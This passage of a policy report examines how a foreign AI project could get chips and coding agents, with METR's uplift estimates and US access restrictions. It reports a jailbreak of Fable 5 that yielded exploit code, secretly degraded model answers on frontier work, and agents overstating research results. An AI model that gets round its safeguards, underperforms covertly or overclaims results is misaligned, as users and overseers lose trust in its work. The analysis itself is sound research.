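Under a 1977 law, the president can declare a national emergency over a foreign threat and forbid Americans to deal with a named person or organisation. Such an order could cut a foreign project off from cloud services, software and American staff as well as chips. In February 2025 President Trump used these powers against the International Criminal Court. The Associated Press later reported that the court's chief prosecutor had lost access to a Microsoft email account, though Microsoft denied that it had stopped serving the court.

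The newest controls concern chips that never reach the country using them. Chinese labs had been renting Nvidia chips in data centres elsewhere in Asia, which gave them the computing power without the import. Since 19 November 2026, advanced chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies have needed a licence, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*. The United States already had about nine times as much AI compute as China, by the estimate in Parrack (2026), *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*

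The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot would expect the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it lost all its overseas chips. The forecast is second-hand, but it is unusually relevant here because Moonshot would keep the same researchers and only its chips would change.

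The rule could serve as a template for similar rules on allies, though it isn't aimed at them. If Washington can set conditions on a data centre in Malaysia based on who rents it, it can do the same in Norway. Leicht thinks Washington could also stop a foreign lab from using chips in the United States.

Whether it would want to is less clear. Nvidia likes having many buyers and has far more influence with the Trump administration than Anthropic does. Chips are also harder to portray as dangerous than a finished model, and many American officials may not take an allied project seriously enough to stop it. Leicht thinks the United States might sell chips to China while refusing them to its allies, because a ban pushes China to develop its own. The danger to an allied project would grow as it succeeded, since a good first model would give US intelligence agencies a reason to worry. By then the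 coalition would have spent much of its money and still be waiting for many of its chips.

### What the allies could withhold in return

America's chip supply also depends on its allies. The Netherlands has ASML, which makes extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, Japan supplies many of the chemicals, and South Korea makes most of the fast memory that AI chips need. Leicht proposes a "coercion shield", under which the whole coalition would agree to restrict such supplies if the United States stopped selling chips to the project. The threat would be aimed at Nvidia as much as at the US government, because Nvidia would lose sales if these supplies were cut off and so would have reason to lobby for the project. The demand would also be modest, since the coalition would only be asking to keep buying chips.

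Threats of this kind can work against Washington. In October 2025 China announced sweeping controls on exports of rare-earth minerals. Within weeks the two governments agreed to a truce in which China suspended most of the new controls and the United States suspended an expansion of its export blacklist. But China is a single government with a near-monopoly on refining rare earths, and it had shown that it was willing to endure a trade war. The coalition would have a dozen governments, and Washington could offer any of them cheap chips or better security guarantees to defect.

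The countries whose embargoes would hurt soonest are also the least likely to join the coalition. Nvidia can't ship its best chips without memory from SK Hynix, Samsung or the American company Micron, so a Korean embargo would be felt within months. Without South Korea and Japan, the coalition would be left with ASML's chipmaking machines. Halting new deliveries would mostly reduce output in later years, because chipmakers could go on using the machines they have. Withdrawing maintenance would act faster, but it would first hit Taiwan's TSMC, which would probably make the project's own chips.

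The United States could also retaliate against ASML directly, because the company makes the light sources for its most advanced machines in San Diego. So far, the United States has mostly pressured the Netherlands rather than the reverse, as when the Dutch government kept ASML from delivering SMIC's machine. A coalition that used its leverage to protect the moonshot could not use it again to bargain for access to American models. Leicht accepts this and regards the shield as a highly risky bet that the project couldn't do without.

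### What to check in a proposal

The first thing to check in a proposal is its delivery schedule. A proposal may announce gigawatts without having a grid connection, a building permit or a confirmed order with Nvidia. The most ambitious European plan that Leicht looked at in March, a one-gigawatt French supercomputer, had only a memorandum of understanding. The most useful date in the schedule is when researchers can run their first large job, because the project should time most of its hiring to that date. A budget that allows much less than Leicht's figure of about $92,000 per chip may have left out the building or the power supply.

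A buyer should also find out who could switch the chips off. An American cloud company could close the project's account overnight if the US government ordered it to, even if the data centre were in Finland. Nvidia said in August 2025 that it builds no remote kill switch into its chips, so chips that the project owned and ran itself would probably keep working, but the project might lose software updates and replacements. Chips fail often in large training runs, so stockpiling spares early would be wise. The contract should say what happens to chips that the project has paid for but not received.

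Dividing the chips by the number of researchers gives a rough idea of what the project can attempt. Leicht's full plan has about 950 Blackwell chips for each of its 3,157 staff. If the same people had all seven gigafactories to themselves, they would have around 115 each. Today's public supercomputers would give them only 18 each, mostly older chips. The count should exclude chips reserved for customers, universities or local start-ups, which the gigafactories are also meant to serve. If a project can't get more chips, it should hire fewer people. Three hundred researchers sharing Europe's 57,000 accelerators would have 190 each, enough for many useful experiments, and their salaries would cost a tenth as much.

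## How much coding agents speed up AI research

Much of the work of turning a research idea into a working experiment is programming, and coding agents now write most of the code at the leading US labs. Estimates of their effect have gone from a small loss of time in early 2025 to a doubling of one lab's pace in late 2026. The agents improved a great deal in between, but the estimates also measure different things. Some measure how long one programmer takes to do one task. Others measure researcher uplift, the factor by which AI tools raise a researcher's total output, including work other than coding. Still others measure research speed-up, the factor by which the tools speed up a whole lab's progress when its computing power stays the same. Research speed-up is usually smaller than researcher uplift, because experiments have to wait for chips however fast people work.

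### METR's trials

The best early measurement came from METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), METR recruited 16 programmers who had worked on large open-source projects for five years on average. The programmers listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then determined whether they could use AI on each of the 246 tasks. METR paid them $150 an hour and had them record their screens.

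The programmers took 19% longer per task with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). They had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. Outside experts in economics and machine learning had forecast savings of nearly 40%.

The slowdown is out of date and doesn't show how fast people work with the agents of late 2026. The programmers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, in a code editor that more than half of them had never tried before. They also knew their projects extremely well, and those projects had strict standards and averaged 1.1 million lines of code, so an assistant could add little to what they knew. The programmers' mistake about their own speed is still relevant, though, because much of the later evidence is self-reported.

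In August 2025 METR began a second trial with newer tools. METR (2026) reports data from 57 programmers, ten of them from the first trial, on more than 800 tasks. The ten returning programmers took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval 38% less to 9% more), which makes them about 1.2 times as fast. The newcomers took 4% less time (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include no change, so AI may not have sped up either group.

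METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because of missing people and tasks. Some programmers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, so refusing meant giving up less money. Of those who took part, 30–50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. One said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. Another completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. People who ran several agents at once also found it hard to say how long each task had taken. The missing people and tasks are mostly the ones that AI helps most, so the true saving was probably larger than measured.

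Trials with an AI-free group have become hard to run, and METR has since tried giving all participants AI, but of different quality. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of active work to speed up a fine-tuning script, a program that trains an existing model further. METR randomly assigned them either Fable 5 or Opus 4.6, a model a few months older. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others got in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast. This was a pilot on a single task with a clear numerical target, the kind of task that suits agents best. But the comparison is close to the one a foreign project needs, because the project may have worse agents than its rivals rather than none.

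### What researchers report

Surveys are easier to run than trials and reach the people whose work matters most here. METR (2026) asked technical workers how much AI tools had increased their speed and the value of their work around March 2026, and the answers averaged about a factor of two. Anthropic staff gave a median factor of four for the same month. Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that by the autumn, Anthropic staff were informally reporting a factor of about 12 from the company's internal models.

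In the 2025 trial, programmers overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. Nobody knows whether people were still as biased in March 2026, but if they were, the factor of two would really be 1.3 and the factor of four would be 2.7. METR also reviewed a staff survey that Anthropic had cited in its February 2026 risk report, and found that it gave little evidence because the sample was small and the questions were coarse. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

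### From code output to researcher uplift

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports the widely quoted figure that each contributor merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. The multiple was 2.5 at the end of 2025 and 5.8 in the first quarter of 2026. Writing eight times as much code does not produce eight times as much research, but the figure is still useful for estimating how much more research gets done. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal view that some colleagues dispute, estimated that increase.

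The simplest version uses the Cobb-Douglas function, a standard economic model of how two inputs combine:

research output = code^β × other work^(1−β)

Here β is the share of working time that went on coding before agents arrived. "Other work" means reading, thinking, talking to colleagues and interpreting results. Suppose that agents don't help with any of it, so that the amount of other work stays the same. If code output rises by a factor M, the researcher uplift U is then

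U = M^β

With M = 8 and half of the time spent coding, U = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.83.

The Cobb-Douglas function assumes that people go on dividing their time as they did before. In reality they might not. If code is only useful together with careful thought, then faster coding will leave thinking as the bottleneck, and researchers will move their hours there. If extra code can stand in for thought, for example because it is easier to try ten variants than to work out which is best, they will spend more hours coding. Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is low when two inputs are needed together and high when one can replace the other. Cobb-Douglas is the special case σ = 1. In the general case, if agents make each hour of coding s times as productive and researchers divide their time sensibly, the uplift is

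U = [β·s^(σ−1) + (1−β)]^(1/(σ−1))

Nobody outside Anthropic can observe s directly. But code output is s multiplied by the change in time spent coding, and under this model coding time changes by a factor of (s/U)^(σ−1). Multiplying the two gives

M = s · (s/U)^(σ−1) = s^σ · U^(1−σ)

With M fixed at 8 and β at one half, each value of σ determines s and U. If code and other work are hard to swap (σ = 0.5), s ≈ 23.3 and the uplift is U = (0.5/√23.3 + 0.5)^(−2) ≈ 2.75. These values recover M, since √23.3 × √2.75 ≈ 8. If they are easy to swap (σ = 2), s ≈ 4.8 and U = (4.8 + 1)/2 = 2.9, which also recovers M, since 4.8² / 2.9 ≈ 8.

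| Substitutability σ | Speed-up per hour of coding, s | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift, U |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | About 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

The last column varies little, although the first two describe very different workplaces. At σ = 0.5, agents are extremely fast, and researchers, who have largely stopped coding, gain mostly from having more time to think. At σ = 2, agents are only moderately fast, but researchers code for most of the day. The rows at the edges are less plausible, since few people at Anthropic can be spending only 3.5% of their time on code. The observed eightfold increase in code output rules out σ = 0, where every unit of code needs a matching unit of other work and output could at most have doubled.

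This stability is partly luck, because the effect of σ on the estimate nearly cancels when M is close to e² (about 7.4), and Anthropic's figure was 8. If code output reached 30 times the old level, assuming σ = 0.5 instead of 1 would lower the estimated uplift by about a third, from 5.5 to 3.5. The method will therefore work less well for later figures than for the 2026 one.

The share of time spent coding matters far more than σ. Kwa chose one half because it was roughly the median guess among the people consulted. The Cobb-Douglas uplift falls to 1.9 if the true share is 30% and rises to 4.3 if it is 70%. A time-use survey at one lab would narrow this range more than further economic modelling would.

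### Why eight times the code may mean less

The calculation treats a line of code written in 2026 as worth the same as one from 2023, which is doubtful for several reasons. One is that agents tend to write wordy code. In METR's 2025 trial, the ten programmers who could be compared added 1.2 to 2.6 times as many lines per task when they had AI, with a central estimate of 1.83. If Anthropic's code has grown wordier by a factor of 1.83, the real increase in output is 4.4-fold and the uplift drops to about 2.1. But wordiness probably doesn't explain the recent growth, because agents already wrote most of the code when output was 2.5 times the old level, and Kwa has seen little sign that newer Claude models are much wordier than older ones.

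Agents also speed up some kinds of code more than others. An error in a script that draws a chart does little harm, but one in the software that controls a large training run can waste weeks of computing power, so people check that software line by line. Kwa models this by giving high-stakes code only the cube root of the speed-up on low-stakes code. If the two kinds took equal time before agents, agents would make low-stakes coding 23 times as fast and high-stakes coding 2.8 times as fast, for an uplift of 2.5. Plausible variations give 2.3 to 2.7, or about 1.8 to 2.1 if the code is also 1.83 times as wordy.

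A third possibility is that people now write a lot of code that hardly matters. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool that draws a project's dependencies and a complete redo of a project's statistics for one sanity check. No one would have spent a week doing either by hand. Researchers may keep writing such code even when it wastes their time, partly because directing agents can be more fun than thinking. Managers can also see and praise the amount of code merged. Anthropic's count covers everyone who contributes code, including people who build products and do no research.

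These discounts multiply. If the code is 1.5 times as wordy and half of what remains is nearly worthless, the factor of eight shrinks to 2.7 and the uplift falls from 2.83 to 1.6. The uplift could also be higher, because agents help with reading, writing and analysis. If they make that other half of the job just 1.3 times as fast, the uplift rises from 2.83 to 3.2. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5. The model is a better basis for an estimate than staff surveys, but anything from 1.6 to a little over 3 seems defensible for mid-2026.

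### From a faster researcher to a faster lab

To get from researcher uplift to research speed-up, Kwa uses a rough rule from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research:

research speed-up = labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

The terms for labour and compute are both growth factors. With compute held fixed, an uplift of 2.83 gives a speed-up of 2.83^0.55 ≈ 1.77. Kwa's central estimate of 2.5 gives 1.66, and the pessimistic estimate of 1.6 gives 1.3. Agents would need to provide an uplift of about 3.5 to double a lab's pace. This helps explain why Anthropic could write in April 2026 that AI was "well short of" doubling its progress, even though its staff were producing several times as much code.

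The exponents are a judgement and could be too high or too low. If the rule is roughly right, a lab without agents would need about 3.6 times as much research compute to match a lab with an uplift of 2.83. For Leicht's coalition, which already plans to buy three million chips, the extra chips would cost far more than every other item in the budget combined.

Hiring more people is an even poorer substitute. Kwa's uplift is serial, meaning it is as useful as having every researcher do everything faster. Cotra, who also works at METR, compares a tenfold uplift to a bubble in which researchers live through ten days for each day outside. Ten times as many researchers would get much less done, because research is largely sequential. Monday's result determines what to try on Tuesday, so ten people can't do ten successive steps at once. They also duplicate one another's work and spend time on explanations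 and meetings.

Suppose that a team's output grows with the square root of its size, so that four people do twice as much as one. Matching an uplift of 2.83 would then take eight times as many people, or 1,200 senior researchers instead of Leicht's 150. They would probably be hard to find, since the headhunter's guess is that China has about 200 people able to lead a large pretraining run. The square root is only an illustration, but any realistic figure would also require many more people. The gap is smaller to the extent that agents resemble extra staff, which they partly do because one person can run several at once.

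Coding agents don't shorten every step. A training run that takes three weeks on the available chips still takes three weeks unless someone makes it more efficient. If a lab's staff prepare experiments three times as fast with the same chips, the experiments will soon have to wait for chips to be free.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most direct evidence on a whole lab is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic from August to October 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the results.

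METR measured Anthropic's progress with the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which includes scores for unreleased models. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speedup. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors probably mattered more at the start. If 80% is right, AI alone raised the pace by a factor of about 1.7.

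The estimate depends heavily on how one analyses the scores. Other reasonable choices give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowers the figure to 1.4. METR suggests that this drop occurs either because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the company's recent progress look faster than it was, or because Anthropic tunes its models to tests less than its rivals do. A foreign project has to catch the best model from any lab, so 1.4 may well be the more relevant figure.

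The shape of the trend is also disputed. In *dprkay's Shortform*, a comment on the online forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph several ways and found that the data also fit a single jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by progress at 1.63 times the old rate. In that case, part of the year's gain was a one-off. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that the public models alone could fit one jump with no change in pace, but argues that the unreleased models rule this out. The result surprised some specialists. Greenblatt, whose rule appears above, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

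Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check it. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check on how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities. METR took no payment, and it disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic. METR's judgement deserves some weight, but readers have to take much of it on trust.

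Anthropic said the redactions removed information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The leaders of a foreign project would badly want to know where agents help most and what slows research down once coding is fast. Someone who left Anthropic in late 2026 would know some of that, though telling a new employer could breach trade-secret law.

Cotra reaches a much higher estimate from the same assessment, a researcher uplift of about tenfold. A model's capability depends on both training compute and algorithms. If overall progress doubled while compute grew no faster than before, algorithms must have improved more than twice as fast, and Cotra puts the factor at 2 to 3. Improving algorithms takes both researchers and experiments. If the two matter equally, researcher uplift must be the square of that factor, or 4 to 9. Easy discoveries also run out sooner when a lab works faster, so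 Cotra raises the estimate further to account for the extra uplift needed to sustain the new pace.

That is four times Kwa's central estimate. Kwa's data stop in the second quarter, and agents have improved since then, but most of the gap comes from the starting figure. If we start from 1.4 instead of 2, the same reasoning implies that algorithms would have to improve 1.6 to 1.8 times as fast and that the uplift would be 2.6 to 3.2, before any allowance for discoveries running out. Researcher uplift is very uncertain because each step in inferring it from a lab's progress magnifies the error. The research speed-up is less uncertain. METR's two main figures imply 1.3 to 1.7 once the share due to AI is taken out, and the code data gave 1.3 to 1.8 for a few months earlier.

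The speed-up will probably increase. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the relevant skills are also getting harder to measure, so later estimates may be less certain than this one.

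### What agents still do badly

METR reports that AI working without human help can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training a model. Researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life" suggesting that this could change soon.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide when to scale up. OpenAI published more detailed figures two months later. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They passed 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference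 software, which runs finished models. OpenAI's heaviest users ran up $23,000 a day in agent computing costs. Leicht's $3 billion for coding agents comes to about $2,500 per employee per working day, which would cover ordinary use by everyone but not use on that scale.

Inventing a new method is harder than any of these tasks. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI asked models to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published. The human technique, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. The models had never seen the paper, and they could run experiments on thousands of dollars' worth of chip time. Their best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's gain. Owen and Bye also warn that AI will claim better results than this, which is a problem for anyone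 who relies on an agent's summary to decide what to try next.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models because the human method worked well enough to publish, and the test leaves out the many human attempts that failed. The comparison also uses only one human method. Still, 15% is far below parity, even though these models were already making researchers much faster at other things.

Agents also seem to help less with judging ideas than with carrying them out. In April 2026 Anthropic wrote, in a passage Kwa quotes, that the acceleration from AI was "concentrated in engineering execution rather than research judgment". Anthropic hasn't published how it made its estimate, and agents have improved since then, but in September OpenAI still left research judgment to people.

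### What this means for hired judgement

This pattern supports the part of the hiring plan that recruits researchers for their judgement. Agents are good at work that a project could have hired ordinary programmers to do, but so far they help much less in choosing which experiments to run. Researchers from a frontier lab have practised making that choice with more computing power than anyone else has had. Their judgement also matters more when they have good agents, because each decision then directs more work. With an uplift of 2.5, a team gets two and a half times as much out of a good research direction, but it also runs useless experiments two and a half times as fast if it picks a bad one.

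Without agents, the same recruits would spend perhaps half their time writing code, as they did in 2023. The project would pay $5–8 million a year for people and use their scarcest skill only half the time. It could give each of them a few programmers, which is partly what Leicht's 3,000 technical staff would be for, but explaining an experiment to a colleague and waiting for the code is slower than handing it to an agent.

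Agents also change which recruits are most valuable. Monitoring training runs for problems used to be a rare skill, but agents now do much of it well. The engineers who build the underlying software are harder to replace, judging by how often agents fail at OpenAI's inference tasks. A project with access to good agents should therefore spend less on people to monitor runs and more on people who can design the system or decide when to abandon an idea.

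The judgement of hired researchers may not stay valuable for long. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. On Leicht's schedule, a project launched now would deploy its first frontier model around the end of 2028, and by then its rivals might have AI that can supply the same judgement. Epoch AI's result makes OpenAI's date look ambitious, but OpenAI says it met its previous goal, an AI research intern, on time.

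## Which coding agents a foreign project can use

Hired researchers need good agents to make the most of their judgement, but a foreign project doesn't control which agents it may use. A coding agent consists of a model, which determines the next step, and a program around it, called a scaffold, which lets the model read files and run commands. Scaffolds are easy to replace. For example, OpenAI publishes the source code of Codex's command-line program, and volunteers maintain several other scaffolds. Models are harder to replace because the best ones run only on servers that their developers or large American cloud companies control. A customer who loses permission to use one of these models loses the agent the same day.

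| Option, best first | Quality | Who can withhold it | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| A US lab's unreleased internal agents | The best in existence | The lab | It doesn't sell them |
| A US lab's public agents | Some months behind the internal ones | The lab, its cloud partners and the US government | Contract terms, country lists, blocks in the software, export controls |
| Open-weight agents, mostly Chinese | Roughly half a year behind the public ones | The developer or its government, for future versions only | Ending publication; copies already downloaded keep working |
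| Agents the project trains itself | Poor until the project has a good model | Nobody directly | Chip controls can delay the training |
| None | Researchers write code by hand, as in 2023 | – | – |

A foreign project cannot realistically get the agents in the first row. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Anthropic revealed its Mythos model in April 2026 but released nothing of that class to the public until Fable 5 on 9 June. Outside programmers were therefore at least two months behind Anthropic's own, and anyone who resigned in May to join a foreign project gave up the better tool. If the project did well, its own agent would eventually overtake the one it had downloaded, and the third and fourth rows would change places.

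### Contracts and country lists

All three leading labs forbid customers from using their models to build rival ones. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* bars customers from using Claude to build a competing product or train a competing model. OpenAI's services agreement forbids customers from using its models' output to develop competing models, with narrow exceptions, and ConductAtlas' *No Use of Output to Compete with OpenAI* records the same ban in OpenAI's European terms. Google's Gemini API terms have a similar clause. Read literally, OpenAI's ban covers not only distillation but also a training script that Codex wrote, because code is output too.

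A foreign project would therefore need a special contract to use agents that ordinary developers can buy without one. Even then it would have little protection. Under its standard terms, Anthropic can end a contract without cause on 30 days' notice, or at once if it believes the law forbids the service. It can also suspend a customer immediately if it reasonably believes that the customer is building a competitor. European customers sign with Anthropic's Irish subsidiary and can take disputes to arbitration in Dublin. But the terms exclude compensation for lost profits and for suspensions, and cap most other claims at the previous year's fees, so a project whose research stopped for three months could not recover the cost of the delay.

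Anthropic has cut off competitors before. In June 2025, with less than a week's notice, it cut most of the Claude capacity it supplied to Windsurf, a coding start-up that OpenAI was reportedly about to buy. Two months later it revoked OpenAI's access to Claude, and told Wired that OpenAI's engineers had been using Claude Code in breach of the terms. It hasn't cut off every rival, though. Business Insider reported in 2025 that Meta's internal coding assistant ran partly on Claude, while Meta was building its own models. Anthropic seems to decide based on how threatening the customer looks, so a project that recruits from the lab whose agents it wants to buy would risk being cut off.

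Separate rules exclude whole countries. None of the three labs offers its models in mainland China, and OpenAI has blocked API requests from there since July 2024. Chinese companies could still buy access through subsidiaries elsewhere until September 2025, when Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) extended the exclusion to companies controlled by owners in places such as China, wherever the companies operate. This includes any company more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by firms headquartered in an excluded country. A European or Canadian project is not excluded unless it accepts Chinese money on terms that give the investor control.

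### Fable 5 and frontier development

Anthropic also restricts some of this work in the software itself. In *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, Willison (2026) quotes the original 319-page version of the system card published with Fable 5, which describes the model's tests and safeguards. In the quoted passage, Anthropic disclosed that it was limiting Fable's effectiveness on frontier model development, such as work on pretraining pipelines, software for training across many machines, and AI chip design. Fable openly passed risky requests about cybersecurity and biology to a weaker model, but it would still answer requests about frontier development, less well and without notifying the user. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Restricts Claude Fable 5 on Frontier AI Development Tasks*, Anthropic's methods were altered prompts, light additional training, and "steering vectors",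 adjustments to a model's internal activity while it runs.

Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic (Fortune, 2026) and fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The share of traffic is tiny because the total includes everyone's essays, spreadsheets and websites. A foreign project would be among the affected organisations. If those organisations used Claude about as much as the average customer, the limits would have affected at least 30% of their requests. Companies that build AI probably use Claude more than average, which would lower that share, but it would still be far above 0.03%.

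The limits stayed secret for about two days. Programmers objected that they could no longer tell whether a bad answer was a mistake or a deliberate limit, and on 10 June Anthropic apologised and promised to make the limits visible. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), revised the next day, classifiers (small AI systems that check each request) detect work on frontier development. In Anthropic's apps, they pass these requests to the latest Opus model, with a notice to the user. Programmers who connect their own software to Fable get a refusal with a reason, unless they have set up a substitute model.

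The restriction is still in force in this visible form. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* lists Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 as the affected models and Opus 5 as the current substitute. Its examples now include writing kernels (the small programs that carry out calculations on a chip) for certain non-standard chips. That would affect Chinese labs that use Huawei's processors, and possibly an allied project that had lost access to Nvidia's. EconoTimes was still describing the hidden version as current on 27 November, so other accounts may also be out of date.

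Agents run into the restriction more easily than people who type single questions, because the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, and an agent that maintains a training system constantly reads that system's code. Once Anthropic's apps switch a conversation to Opus, it stays there until the user changes it back. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, harmless machine-learning work can also trigger the check, and customers pay for refusals in this category even if the model produced no output. Anthropic charges for them because it measures few false alarms in this category, and because free refusals would make it cheaper to probe the safeguards.

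Anthropic gives two reasons for the policy. In the card, it worries about speeding up developers whose models would be as dangerous as its own but might have weaker safeguards. A spokesperson told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the company also doesn't want to help adversaries improve their chips. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, proposed the reverse, that the lab with the best model should promise not to use it for frontier research and everyone else should be free to. Howard's rule would slow the leader and let the rest catch up, which is what a foreign project wants, but it would also help the careless developers Anthropic worries about. The flaw in Anthropic's rule is that it protects the company's lead even against careful rivals. Anthropic runs a verification programme for legitimate cybersecurity work, but its help page lists no such route for people who build models.

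The software restriction alone would slow a project on some tasks but stop it on few, because Opus 5 is also a strong agent. The contract is the bigger obstacle because it forbids using any Claude model, including Opus, to build a rival.

### The directive of June 2026

On Friday 12 June, three days after Fable 5's release, Anthropic received an export-control directive to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the less restricted version for vetted partners. The order applied inside and outside the United States and covered Anthropic's own foreign staff. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security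 concern. Because the company could not reliably check nationality in real time, it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) attributes the order to Amazon researchers' discovery of a way around Fable's safeguards. With it, they got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic replied that weaker models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit code. There may have been other motives. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Tom Reed cited a Wired report that the order was partly a reaction to Anthropic's giving Mythos to SK Telecom, a South Korean company that the administration accused of links to China.

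The government restored access to Mythos 5 for some American organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, after 19 days. According to Fortune (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but interrupts harmless coding and debugging more often. It also promised the government earlier access to its strongest models, joint research teams and a share of its computing power.

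Americans lost Fable too, and no foreign market got worse treatment, so Leicht called the episode a red herring for allies. His argument doesn't hold for Mythos, because Anthropic was still negotiating over its international partners' access four days after the first American organisations had regained theirs. The government had also aimed the original order only at foreigners, and Americans lost access because Anthropic couldn't tell which users were foreign. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises AI companies and their customers to consider whether they need ways to establish users' nationality. If they build such checks, a future directive could cut off foreigners without affecting American voters, and officials would have less reason to lift it after 19 days, as they did this one.

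The short ban would have done a foreign project little damage, because its programmers could have switched to Opus 4.8, or to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which the order didn't cover. A project with contracts at two or three labs is fairly safe from an order against one of them, but not from a rule covering all frontier models. The directive also created an opportunity for recruiters, because foreign researchers in San Francisco learned that they could lose access to their own employer's best model overnight. If such an order lasted, some of them might prefer to work elsewhere.

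### What Chinese developers did

Chinese companies have faced these restrictions longest, but they were still buying a good deal of Claude in 2025, mostly through foreign subsidiaries. The Decoder describes a growing number of such subsidiaries in Singapore and names ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba among the companies that the ownership rule could affect. An Anthropic executive put the lost revenue in "the low hundreds of millions of dollars", according to Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025). Anthropic's annualised revenue was then about $5 billion, so Chinese-owned companies may have accounted for between 2% and 6% of its sales. Some people in China have continued to use American agents without authorisation.

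In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese labs of distillation, which means training their own models on Claude's outputs. It attributed more than 13 million of the 16 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. It said MiniMax had concentrated on coding and tool use, and had redirected almost half of its traffic to a new Claude model within a day of the model's release. This shows that the labs thought Claude was better at coding than their own models, but not how many of their engineers used it for everyday work.

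Many users of Claude could switch without changing how they worked. Moonshot, Zhipu and DeepSeek had built their services to accept requests in Claude's format, so a programmer could keep the Claude Code scaffold and use it with a Chinese model. Zhipu advertised a cheap migration package almost as soon as Anthropic announced the ownership rule. ByteDance's coding tool Trae, which had offered Claude to users outside China, dropped it that November. The labs also developed their own agents, such as Moonshot's Kimi Code and Zhipu's ZCode, which reduced their dependence on American scaffolds as well as American models.

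Seven months after the ownership rule, Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, which was about five months behind the frontier on Epoch AI's index. Losing lawful access to Claude evidently didn't stop Moonshot from getting that close. But this is limited evidence that a project can do without the best agents, because unauthorised use and distillation may have replaced much of what the rule took away, and nobody knows how fast Moonshot would have moved with unrestricted access. China also had several strong labs ready to sell a substitute, whereas an allied project that lost American agents would have few allied alternatives besides Mistral's Devstral coding models.

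### How far behind the open-weight agents are

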